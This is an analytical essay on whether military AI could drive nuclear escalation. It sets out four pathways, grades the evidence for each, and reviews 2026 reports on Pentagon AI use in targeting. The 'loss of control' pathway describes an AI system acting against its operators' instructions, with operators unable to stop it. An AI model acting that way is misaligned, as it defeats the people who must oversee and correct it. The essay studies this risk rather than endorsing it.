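# From military AI to catastrophic escalation: the assumptions in the argument and how to test them

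## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Military AI integration is the use of artificial intelligence in the regular work of armed forces, including office tasks, sorting intelligence, choosing targets and steering weapons. All nine states with nuclear weapons are investing in it, according to a June 2025 paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Some researchers and retired officers believe this integration could end in catastrophe, and they make fairly similar arguments.

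According to the argument, as AI systems become more capable, armed forces build them into more of their work because they expect to see more and decide faster than a rival. Human oversight, meaning a person's real ability to understand, question and stop what a system proposes or does, then shrinks because the systems work faster than people can check and people come to trust them. Forces reorganise around the systems until they reach strategic dependence, meaning they cannot stop using the systems without losing a capability they believe they need. The final step is a crisis between nuclear-armed states in which a wrong output, a clash between automated systems or the fear of a disarming attack leads to catastrophic escalation, meaning the use of nuclear weapons or a war with a comparable death toll. In another version, the final step is loss of control, meaning an AI system acts against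 its operators' instructions or intentions and they cannot stop or correct it in time.

James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, has described most of this in fiction. In the first scenario of Johnson (2025, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*), a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel in 2030. China's AI-enabled command systems classify the collision as a deliberate provocation and recommend countermeasures, including surveillance drones and the mobilisation of missile defences. Taiwan's systems classify those moves as aggression and automatically deploy coastal missile batteries. Officers cannot keep up with the stream of recommendations, diplomacy stops playing a role, and within 48 hours there is a limited nuclear exchange.

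Writers differ on where the worst danger lies. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, names AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as the most serious long-term risk. NC3 covers the sensors, networks, people and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, is more troubled by AI outside NC3. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he warns of false confidence in the information that reaches leaders from many ordinary military systems.

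### Where the argument came from

The worry predates most of the technology. In the late 1950s the strategist Herman Kahn described "doomsday machines", computers that would recognise an unacceptable provocation and retaliate by themselves. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), published by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, explains that Kahn meant them as a lesson in how not to conduct nuclear strategy.

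The Soviet Union came closest to building an automatic nuclear launch system. Late in the Cold War, its leaders feared an attack that would kill them before they could order retaliation. They reportedly considered a system, nicknamed Dead Hand, that would launch the surviving missiles automatically if it could not reach the political leadership. Geist and Lohn report that Soviet leaders seem to have rejected this design for Perimetr, which hands launch authority to field commanders and always requires a human to act. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, describe the deployed system as more automatic. In their account, a small crew remained, but in a crisis the system could launch the arsenal more or less by itself once its sensors registered an attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin.

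An American research project of the late 1980s, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, was meant to turn reconnaissance data into plans for destroying the Soviet Union's mobile missile launchers. Crewed bombers would carry out the attack. Maas and colleagues recall that in the same decade Alan Borning questioned whether computers in nuclear command could do the jobs planners gave them, and the Soviet scholar Boris Raushenbakh wrote that "[t]otal computerization of any battle system is fraught with grave danger".

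The present academic literature dates from about 2018. RAND had held three workshops the year before, at which nuclear specialists and AI researchers looked ahead to 2040. Participants appeared to agree that advanced AI could badly weaken strategic stability, the situation in which no nuclear-armed state has a reason to strike first. They did not agree on how. Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions they heard into three camps:

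- "Complacents" thought the relevant tasks too hard, and the data too thin, for AI to change much.
- "Alarmists" thought that algorithms that barely worked would frighten rivals and could fail in use.
- "Subversionists" looked at an adversary's ability to trick or corrupt the AI, which could make war more or less likely.

Geist and Lohn also described a hopeful case, in which a proven AI adviser reduces human error and the risk of miscalculation. Their companion article, *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* (Lohn and Geist, 2018), says that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never controls a nuclear weapon. Most later writers took up this idea.

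Johnson developed that idea in his book *AI and the Bomb* (2023). According to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review of the book, he treats unplanned escalation as central to nuclear risk and describes an "AI security dilemma". In the ordinary security dilemma, one state's defensive preparations threaten its neighbours, who respond in kind. Johnson thinks AI makes this worse because breakthroughs may come very fast, civilian technology can have hidden military uses, and private firms outside state control build much of the technology.

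Maas and colleagues brought military AI into the study of global catastrophic risk. They defined a global catastrophe as at least one million deaths across several regions within minutes to several years. They thought swarms of autonomous weapons were unlikely to reach that threshold in the near term, and saw greater potential for catastrophe at the intersection of AI and nuclear weapons.

### Four kinds of military AI

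The phrase "military AI" covers systems that have little in common. A language-model assistant is a general-purpose program, like ChatGPT, that answers questions and drafts text. A staff officer might use one to summarise reports or frame a planning problem. Shanahan considers these assistants an underestimated risk because text they generate for an ordinary purpose can end up in an assessment that nuclear planners read, with no indication of where it came from. Developers also turn language models into agents, which carry out tasks across several computer systems with little or no human direction.

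A decision-support system is software that sorts information or proposes options for a human who decides. SIPRI separates three functions. Descriptive software organises data, for example in a live map of enemy positions. Predictive software estimates what will happen next, which is fairly easy for a missile's impact point and much harder for an adversary's intentions. Prescriptive software recommends a course of action. Some decision-support systems contain a language model, which is one reason people confuse the two, but many do not.

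An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without further human action once someone has launched it or switched it on. Such weapons predate modern AI. Maas and colleagues cite torpedoes that homed in on sound during the Second World War and the close-in guns that dozens of countries use to defend their warships against missiles. A newer example is Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead, which will reportedly operate autonomously after launch.

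AI in early warning reads data from satellites, radars and other sensors and estimates whether an attack is under way. It does not fire weapons and need not recommend any action. Messmer (2025) writes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that software could give leaders more time to think by recognising patterns faster than people do, but that a false positive could lead them to believe missiles are coming when none are. The design also matters, because engineers can trace how a system that follows fixed rules reached its answer, and it always gives the same answer to the same data. The reasoning of a neural network is hard to reconstruct. It also learns patterns from examples, and there are few real nuclear crises from which it could learn.

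### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about all these systems centre on how much control a human has. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves, as when software proposes a target and an officer must authorise the strike. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as when a warship's close-in gun fires at an incoming missile unless a sailor stops it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the system is running. A homing torpedo that takes no guidance after launch works this way, and the fully automatic version of Dead Hand would have controlled a nuclear arsenal in the same way.

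The standard illustration of a human in the loop comes from September 1983. A Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought it unlikely that an American attack would consist of only five, and he knew that the system was new and had undergone little testing. He did not report an attack. Sunlight passing through clouds had set off the false alarm.

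American policy uses the same vocabulary. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on NC3 cites the government's 2022 commitment to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear use. It also cites General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who said his command would use AI to speed up human decisions while keeping the human in the loop. A human in the loop is a formal arrangement. The person may have the power to approve but lack the time or knowledge to refuse, and may also have automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Human oversight in the sense used above is therefore a stricter condition.

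### Three kinds of escalation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and strategists classify it by what the people involved intended. It is deliberate when a state means to escalate. For example, a government losing a conventional war might use a nuclear weapon to halt the enemy's offensive.

Escalation is inadvertent when a state acts deliberately but crosses a line it did not see. SIPRI's example is a cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear forces. The attacker may want only to disrupt conventional operations, but the victim responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. The mistake is easy to make because militaries often use the same satellites, launchers and command posts for conventional and nuclear forces.

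Escalation is accidental when nobody intended the act itself. In Johnson's second scenario, set during a war over Taiwan, a US naval vessel's AI system misclassifies a Chinese drone swarm on reconnaissance as an imminent attack and fires first.

Sources use "accidental" and "inadvertent" inconsistently. SIPRI counts mistaken actions as accidental, which could include a launch in response to a false alarm. Maas and colleagues call nuclear use based on incorrect information inadvertent, and Messmer uses the same word for what Petrov prevented. "Inadvertent" fits a false-alarm launch better, because the leader intends to retaliate and does not realize that the launch would be the first of the war. Maas and colleagues, like Johnson, add "catalytic" escalation, in which a third party provokes a nuclear war between two others, for instance by corrupting their warning data.

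Much of nuclear strategy rests on second-strike forces, the weapons a state expects to still have for retaliation after an attack. These are chiefly missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. They deter a first strike because the attacker would still suffer a devastating reply. A state that doubts its own second-strike forces would survive has a reason to fire early.

### From a sensor reading to a nuclear order

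In the United States the president alone can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the command of nuclear forces, the president may consult military advisers, who must then transmit and implement the order. By one estimate, some 250 ground, space and airborne systems support that decision. Under a warning rule called dual phenomenology, officers draw on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, before telling the president that an attack is under way.

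Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer, wrote the most detailed public timetable in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). It is his unofficial reconstruction of the sequence for a Russian missile attack. The last column below lists where AI could be used, whether or not any state has used it there.

| Step | Minutes after Russian launch | What happens | Where AI could enter |
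|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | A satellite detects the hot plume of a missile and alerts the warning centres | Telling a missile from other heat sources |
| Assessment | 4, with radar confirmation at 10 to 15 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat | Combining sensor data; predicting targets |
| Conference | 4 to 10 | Officers notify the president and call advisers; the head of Strategic Command briefs on the threat and the options | Summarising intelligence; ranking options; estimating casualties |
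| Presidential decision | 10 to 17 | The president deliberates and may consult others | Advice on the adversary's intentions |
| Authenticated order | 17 to 22 | The president chooses an option and proves their identity with a code; the Pentagon transmits the order; crews verify it | Drawing up target lists; routing and checking messages |

Land-based missiles would leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27, just before the first Russian warheads arrived. The president has about seven minutes to decide. Radar confirmation, the second half of the two-sensor check, arrives during those minutes, after the first briefing. Senior advisers may not join the call in time, and Blair writes that the ones who join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

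In *Reframing the Nuclear De-Alerting Debate*, Lewis calculates a similar limit. Russian land-based missiles need less than thirty minutes to reach the United States, and the American launch process takes two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines. That leaves at most 28 minutes for warning and decision together if the United States launches land-based missiles, and at most 18 if it launches from submarines.

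These figures apply to launch on warning, the case that leaves the least time, in which a state fires before the incoming warheads land. Russia and the United States keep forces ready to do this, but France does not. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, so they would take longer to launch. China may also require a collective body to authorise nuclear use. Missiles between India and Pakistan would arrive sooner because the two countries are neighbours. Shanahan notes that leaders might have days or weeks in other crises.

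AI outside the sequence could also affect it. SIPRI distinguishes AI within NC3 from AI in the vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons, such as Poseidon, and from AI in conventional forces. The last category is the widest and includes the intelligence software that shapes a leader's view of an adversary in the weeks before any missile launch. Shanahan worries that the leader may not know AI contributed to that view.

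## Setting out the conditions, pathway by pathway

The argument makes many claims, and some could be true while others are false, so nobody can test it all at once. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, combines an arms race in autonomous weapons, the loss of human safeguards and simulations in which AI models recommended nuclear strikes. In February 2026 more than 60 specialists from government, industry and research organisations met in Washington to discuss AI and nuclear weapons, but did not settle whether AI makes the weapons safer or more dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists' summary of the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), recommends specifying the nuclear function, the AI system and the human role before judging the risk.

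"Armed forces will depend on AI" is too vague to check. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using targeting software called the Maven Smart System, matched a unit that had needed more than two thousand during the Iraq war. A more specific claim would be that the corps could not keep up its rate of targeting for a week without Maven. An exercise with the software switched off could disprove that claim.

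### Four pathways

The argument contains at least four routes to catastrophe:

- Misinformed decision: people use force because of false information or bad advice from an AI system.
- Fast interaction: opposing automated systems, or states relying on them, escalate before people can intervene.
- First-strike fear: a state fears that AI lets a rival destroy its second-strike force, and acts on that fear.
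- Loss of control: operators cannot stop an AI system that acts against their instructions or intentions.

Other writers divide the argument differently. Sethi, in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, lists threats to second-strike forces, attacks on NC3, shorter decision times and inflated beliefs about strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) names at least three pathways, including autonomous weapons and AI-assisted decisions. These lists mix causes with outcomes. Shorter decision times, for instance, can contribute to both a misinformed decision and fast interaction. Sorting pathways by what finally sets off the violence gives each one its own sequence of conditions.

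| Condition | Misinformed decision | Fast interaction | First-strike fear | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Integration (shared) | AI output reaches people who can order the use of force | Rival forces automate their responses or rely on AI to respond quickly | A state uses AI to find or target a rival's nuclear forces, or the rival thinks it does | An AI system has access to weapons or networks through which it could do serious harm |
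| 2. Dependence (shared) | The force keeps using the system despite known errors | Neither side is willing to slow its systems down | Not needed | Operators hesitate to shut the system down |
| 3. Trigger (specific to the pathway) | The system produces false information or bad advice | Each side's response provokes a stronger one | The rival doubts that its second-strike force would survive | The system acts against its operators' instructions or intentions |
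| 4. Weak oversight (shared) | Nobody catches the error | People cannot intervene in time | Not needed | Operators cannot stop or correct the system in time |
| 5. Use of force (specific to the pathway) | A leader or commander acts on the output | The systems, or the people relying on them, attack | The rival strikes first, or raises its alert level and then launches by mistake | The system attacks, or its actions provoke an attack |

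On all four pathways, the violence must then escalate to a catastrophic level. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study by the research organisation CNA for the US State Department, assumes that the most likely routes to nuclear use involve a major conventional war. If so, an AI failure in peacetime is much less dangerous than the same failure during a war.

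First-strike fear can arise without weak oversight or dependence on AI. A government could understand its own systems perfectly, deliberate for weeks and still decide that it must strike before it loses the ability to retaliate. Keeping a human in the loop would do little to prevent such a strike.

The pathways can also reinforce each other. Horowitz (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a state that expects to lose a very fast conventional war might adopt launch on warning, or authorise commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. These measures, adopted out of fear, would leave less time to catch a false warning and so make a misinformed decision more likely.

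### How capable the AI has to be

A misinformed decision requires only that people trust a fallible system. McDonnell and colleagues give an example in which very little goes wrong. A leader asks an AI system whether an enemy nuclear attack is likely. The system answers yes because it counts any probability above 50% as likely, but the leader takes the answer to mean something closer to certainty.

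Better systems do not necessarily make this pathway safer. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied, presumably because they stopped checking. Horowitz expects people to overestimate a new technology at first, then trust it too little, and finally learn what it can do. He thinks the danger is greatest in the first period, if armed forces deploy systems that are worse than their users believe.

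In the fast-interaction pathway, systems need speed and permission to act, but little intelligence. A drone that returns fire automatically could take part. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that no AI has to decide to start a war, because escalation can emerge from automated systems, human decisions, incomplete information and pressure to respond.

First-strike fear requires a system that can find hidden missiles or submarines, or a rival who believes that one can. McDonnell and colleagues note that foreign analysts can count tanks but have trouble judging how well software works, so a state might fear a system that would fail in use. The size of the arsenal matters too. SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to remain fairly secure, while smaller ones, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable.

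Loss of control is the most demanding pathway, because the system must both act against instructions and be capable of serious harm. A staff assistant that ignores a formatting instruction meets the first condition but could not do much damage.

### Three grades of evidence

A condition is documented if people have seen it in real operations. It is supported by experiment if they have seen it only in experiments, simulations or close analogues, and speculative if it rests on argument alone. These grades describe the kind of evidence, not the condition's probability, so a speculative condition may be more likely than a documented one.

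Grades can change as research progresses. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) says that earlier writers could only theorise about how AI systems would reason in a nuclear crisis because they had no data on actual AI decisions. The paper's simulations were meant to provide that data.

One condition is that soldiers accept false advice from an AI system. Kahn and colleagues tested this in May 2025 on 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. In each of ten rounds, a cadet had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the cadet then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change the answer. Some of the recommendations were wrong.

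The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under with some university education, who took the same test in 2022. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, this group followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. The cadets did so less often. The researchers suggest that military education may explain the difference, but they cannot prove it. AI tools also became far more common in the three years between the two surveys.

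On this evidence the condition is supported by experiment, although the participants were students answering a survey for a little course credit, not officers in combat. Horowitz's article offers a closer analogue, though one with an older kind of automation. It attributes friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot air-defence missiles in 2003 to false confidence in the system's identification of friend and foe. The condition would count as documented if it were worded as "soldiers accept false output from an automated system". It would be speculative if worded as "a president orders a nuclear strike because of a false AI warning", since neither cadets nor missile crews are a close analogue for a president.

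### Necessary and contributing conditions

A condition is necessary if the pathway cannot lead to catastrophe without it, and contributing if it only makes catastrophe more likely. For example, a false or bad output is necessary for a misinformed decision. Dependence on the system is only contributing, because a commander could act on a false output on the first day the system is in use. Disproving a necessary condition rules out the pathway, while disproving a contributing one only makes catastrophe less likely, so any estimate that combines the conditions has to treat the two kinds differently.

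Many contributing conditions have nothing to do with AI. SIPRI mentions a state's policy on using nuclear weapons first, the number of countries and regions involved in the war, and the distance between the adversaries. Neighbouring adversaries have less warning of an attack, but each also has to fear radioactive fallout on its own territory.

### The same force without AI

Even an AI error that contributed to a war would not show that AI had raised the risk of war, because people and older machines make errors too. Horowitz points out that the false alarm Petrov faced in 1983 did not involve machine learning. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

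The right comparison is therefore with the same force, facing the same adversary in the same crisis, but using human staff and older software. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* recommends this kind of comparison for biological weapons, between people with AI assistance and similar people with only conventional tools. The method works equally well for armed forces.

The West Point experiment allows part of that comparison, because some of the advice supposedly came from a human analyst. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of cases after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. The adviser's level of testing made a larger difference, with cadets changing their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it was still in training. The experiment is evidence that soldiers sometimes accept bad advice, but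 hardly any evidence that they accept it more readily from an AI. AI could still raise the risk by producing more bad advice than a human staff would, or by leaving less time to check it.

False alarms, the errors that staff catch and the minutes a leader has left to decide would be more informative measures for the comparison than the number of wars. Counting wars would be a poor method because, as *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) notes, peace can last under strong pressure to escalate as long as efforts to de-escalate keep up.

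### The case that AI leaves the risk unchanged or lowers it

Horowitz, a former Pentagon official responsible for emerging military technology, takes the rival hypothesis seriously in his contribution to a Texas National Security Review roundtable. He writes that pessimistic arguments generally make "strong negative assumptions" about how uncertainty will shape military technology and doctrine. Some depend, for example, on the assumption that a military would fully automate its early warning. Horowitz asks why it would, when its officers know the software can fail and its leaders want to keep control of nuclear weapons. If the danger makes states more cautious, the pessimistic conclusion no longer follows.

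This alternative makes its own optimistic assumptions, and Horowitz acknowledges several exceptions, including Russia's Poseidon. States that doubt their second-strike forces, perhaps North Korea or Pakistan, may find automation more tempting, and autocratic leaders may prefer software to soldiers who could disobey. He concludes that there is not yet enough evidence to decide between the two sides, and that each could be right at a different stage of a technology's development.

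McDonnell and colleagues list four areas in which AI could reduce nuclear risk:

- Safety and security of the weapons: software could spot faulty parts in the supply chain and keep unauthorised people out of storage sites.
- Survival of nuclear forces: AI could help hide missiles, detect cyberattacks on NC3 and restore damaged communications.
- Decision time: earlier warning and faster transmission of orders would leave leaders longer to think.
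- De-escalation: software could warn that a planned exercise or missile test would cross an adversary's red line.

McDonnell and colleagues name five further uses of AI that could raise or lower the risk: maintenance, conventional forces, nuclear forces, planning and decision support, and missile defence. The list comes from existing literature and expert workshops, so it describes what AI might do, and most of it is as speculative as the pessimistic case. They also warn that poorly implemented systems could backfire.

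Better warning is probably the most direct benefit. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) explains that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Missed attacks matter because they make a surprise first strike more likely to succeed. AI also has plenty of room to improve on human performance. McDonnell and colleagues recall that in the Cuban Missile Crisis, senior officials didn't hear about the Soviet forces until at least 36 hours after an American aircraft had photographed them. They also believe that most of President Kennedy's advisers recommended actions that would have led to nuclear war. Software trained to look for ways out of a crisis might have helped the minority who argued against an attack.

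The main dispute is about time, which McDonnell and colleagues count as both a danger and a benefit. Faster detection helps only if leaders use the extra minutes to think. If both sides use them to act sooner, neither gains any time. One participant in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting argued that delay can calm a crisis, because diplomacy through human channels is slow.

Some pessimists accept part of this case. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) grants that handing decisions to AI could make those decisions more rational, but warns that systems short of superintelligence could miss things that people grasp intuitively. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* accepts that AI may help crisis management as much as it harms it, but still judges that the risk of great-power war is somewhat likely to increase.

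### What one would expect to see if the rival hypothesis were true

If AI did not raise the risk of misinformed decisions, warning teams with AI would pass on no more false alarms and miss no more real attacks than similar teams without it. If AI lowered the risk, they would make fewer of both errors. In either case, officers would reject wrong AI advice at least as often as wrong human advice, and militaries would not deploy systems that failed their tests. A good system would not help if officers distrusted it and ignored its correct warnings.

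If AI did not make fast interaction more dangerous, war games with automated forces would escalate no more often than the same games with human-operated ones. Encounters between real automated systems would end as peacefully as encounters between crewed ships and aircraft. States would build pauses into their systems, and leaders would have at least as much time to decide as before.

If military AI were not increasing fear of a first strike, nuclear-armed states would not raise alert levels, build more weapons or hand launch authority to lower commanders because of a rival's AI. AI would also help them hide missiles and submarines at least as much as it helped rivals find them. However, it is hard to establish why a state changes its nuclear forces. SIPRI thinks China's nuclear build-up probably reflects concern about advanced American conventional weapons, which it expects to become more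 autonomous, but China could have that concern without any AI.

Horowitz says little about loss of control because the article covers software built for specific tasks. If the rival hypothesis held here, operators would detect and stop unauthorised actions before they caused serious harm, including in tests designed to make the systems misbehave. Militaries would also refuse to give AI systems access to anything whose misuse they could not reverse. The comparison would have to include unauthorised acts by people, because the monitoring software that McDonnell and colleagues describe could catch a disloyal insider whom human guards would miss.

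## Finding out what has been integrated, and how near nuclear decisions

All four pathways begin with a military integrating AI, or at least with a rival believing that it has. Armed forces keep much of this integration secret, so outsiders have to piece it together from strategies, budgets, contracts, user counts, statements by commanders and reporting from wars. An announcement proves only that someone wants soldiers to use a system, though people often take it as proof that they do.

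### Plans, money and user counts

A strategy shows what leaders want. On 9 January Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the US Defense Department now calls itself. He ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force and launched seven projects, each due to give a first demonstration within six months. One, Agent Network, develops AI agents for work ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. He wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

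None of this shows that the projects work or that any unit relies on them. The strategy's public text never mentions nuclear weapons, but its classified annex may. Another of the seven, Project Grant, is meant to turn deterrence into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results", a phrase too vague to show whether the project includes nuclear deterrence.

Budgets and contracts show what a government is prepared to pay for, but the figures are easy to confuse. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* puts investment in the Maven Smart System, developed by the software company Palantir, at $13 billion in its headline but $1.3 billion in its text. The smaller figure is a contract ceiling, the most the Pentagon may spend under the contract. The larger one may come from the Pentagon's whole budget for AI and autonomy in fiscal year 2026, which is $13.4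 billion and includes $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft, $1.7 billion for uncrewed vessels and $1.2 billion for supporting AI software.

A letter of 9 March 2026 from Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg is better evidence. According to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, he wanted Maven to become a "program of record" by the end of September. That status brings stable, long-term funding, so the Pentagon evidently means to keep the system.

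User counts are better evidence of use if they cover a stated period. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal through which its staff can use commercial language models. In June 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). The Department of War (2026) stated in a notice that month that 1.6 million people had used the portal at least once.

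On 22 September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, raised that total to 1.7 million out of 3 million personnel. He estimated that about half a million of them use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*), so Michael had probably presented a cumulative total as a daily one. Two days after Mazol spoke, the headline *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave the portal more users in a week than he had counted since its launch. Both figures can be right only if Mazol's was out of date or the officials were counting different things.

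Officials have reasons to favour the larger numbers. Under Hegseth's strategy, future funding depends mainly on measures of usage and of effect on missions. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he had also told every member of the department to log in. A cumulative total includes people who logged in once on his order and never returned.

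### A scale of closeness

Even an accurate count is of little use for judging nuclear risk unless one knows what people use the system for. The scale below runs from office work to the decision to use nuclear weapons. The grades apply to the claim that at least one armed force uses AI for each kind of work, not to how well the AI performs.

| Rung | What AI would do there | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | Draft reports, job descriptions and contracts | Documented |
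| Intelligence analysis | Screen and combine data about an adversary | Documented |
| Targeting | Propose or rank targets, or advise when to strike them | Documented |
| Conventional weapons | Guide a weapon or select what it attacks | Documented |
| Nuclear planning and warning | Interpret signs of a missile attack, or help prepare nuclear options | Supported by experiment |
| Nuclear decision | Choose or order the use of nuclear weapons | Speculative |

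One product can have several uses, some nearer to nuclear decisions than others. Maven began in 2017 as a project to label drone footage. By September 2026 the Pentagon was also finding uses for it in logistics, force readiness and budgeting, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). We can therefore know that a command "uses Maven" without knowing which of these jobs the software does there.

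The scale also measures where the software sits, not how far its output travels, which is why Shanahan worries even about office assistants.

### Office work and intelligence analysis

GenAI.mil belongs mostly on the lowest rung. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a person familiar with its uses at OpenAI, who describes routine, document-heavy work in personnel, logistics and contracting. Michael's example was a report to Congress that takes five hours to draft with AI instead of 200 staff hours. Staff had also built more than 100,000 AI agents by April 2026, though that total may include agents no one still uses.

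The portal may expand to secret and top-secret networks. Hegseth's strategy called for access at all classification levels, but in September Mazol was still describing those networks as the next step, so the portal was at least eight months behind the plan there.

Maven has fewer users, but they do more sensitive work. Mazol says in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) that the number rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran began. Earlier counts are hard to reconcile. Tom's Hardware reported in March that Maven had more than 20,000 active users, four times as many as in March 2024, which implies about 5,000 then. Yet Palantir's technology chief told Congress in 2024 that there were "tens of thousands". Some of these figures may be for accounts and others for people who log in regularly.

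The Marine Corps has published more useful evidence. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that about 5,500 Marines used the system in the month before an August training summit, and that the Corps replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. The usage figure covers a clear period, and the new application made Maven part of a routine task. The licence that opened Maven to every Marine command on 1 October is weaker evidence because it only permits use.

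### Targeting in the war with Iran

The best evidence for the middle of the scale comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data. He said in a video, quoted in TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*, that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

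His spokesman told Bloomberg that AI did the initial screening of incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the operations, who said the forces were using Maven. They also said that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, had become central to the work despite the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Maven draws on more than 150 sources of data.

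A commander confirmed the general use of AI, and people inside the operation named the systems. These accounts support each other, which is enough to grade the use of AI in intelligence analysis and targeting as documented. It is harder to establish how much of the targeting the AI did.

American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days, an average of roughly 340 a day. According to The Decoder, the Washington Post reported that the system had suggested "hundreds" of targets, with coordinates and an order of priority. A guest on Science Friday later credited the Post with reporting that Claude had identified around 1,000, confusing the number of targets struck with the number the AI found. Tom's Hardware reports an official's statement that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, which invites the same mistake. That figure is the system's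 capacity and does not show how many recommendations officers received or accepted.

Pentagon officials also contradict each other. Terrill reports officials saying they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. Michael said in June that specialists still draw up target lists "independent of AI", and that AI then advises on the best time to strike by comparing the weather with the positions of American and allied forces. Both accounts could be true if "identify" means locating targets that people had already chosen. To settle the matter, the Pentagon would have to publish how many strikes began with an AI recommendation and how many recommendations officers rejected.

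The claims about speed are more specific. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, collects several in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. In one, a general credits AI with cutting the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. That would protect aircrews but has little to do with choosing targets. The claim comes from a commander with a stake in the programme, and nobody has published a comparison with the same operation without AI.

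A high rate of strikes is also poor evidence of military success. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) notes that by July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. The strike totals also do not separate correct targets from mistaken ones. AI's part in the first day's strike on a school in Minab is still disputed.

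### Israel, Ukraine, Russia and China

Israel, a nuclear-armed state, has used targeting software for years. Brennan names two systems, Gospel and Lavender, which combine intelligence and recommend targets. She also says Central Command reportedly used a tool like Maven to help Saudi Arabia develop targets against the Houthis in Yemen. According to Tom's Hardware, NATO acquired its own version of Maven in March 2025, so counting only American users understates how widely Maven is used.

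The United States also used Maven to supply target coordinates to Ukrainian forces in 2022. In the same war, both Ukraine and Russia have fielded drones whose software can stay locked on a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. The use of AI in conventional weapons is therefore documented, though software that follows a target picked by a person is far less autonomous than a weapon that chooses its own.

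Most of the Russian evidence on systems closer to nuclear weapons concerns Poseidon and Perimetr. Perimetr is older than modern AI, so it shows only that a state has considered automating a launch.

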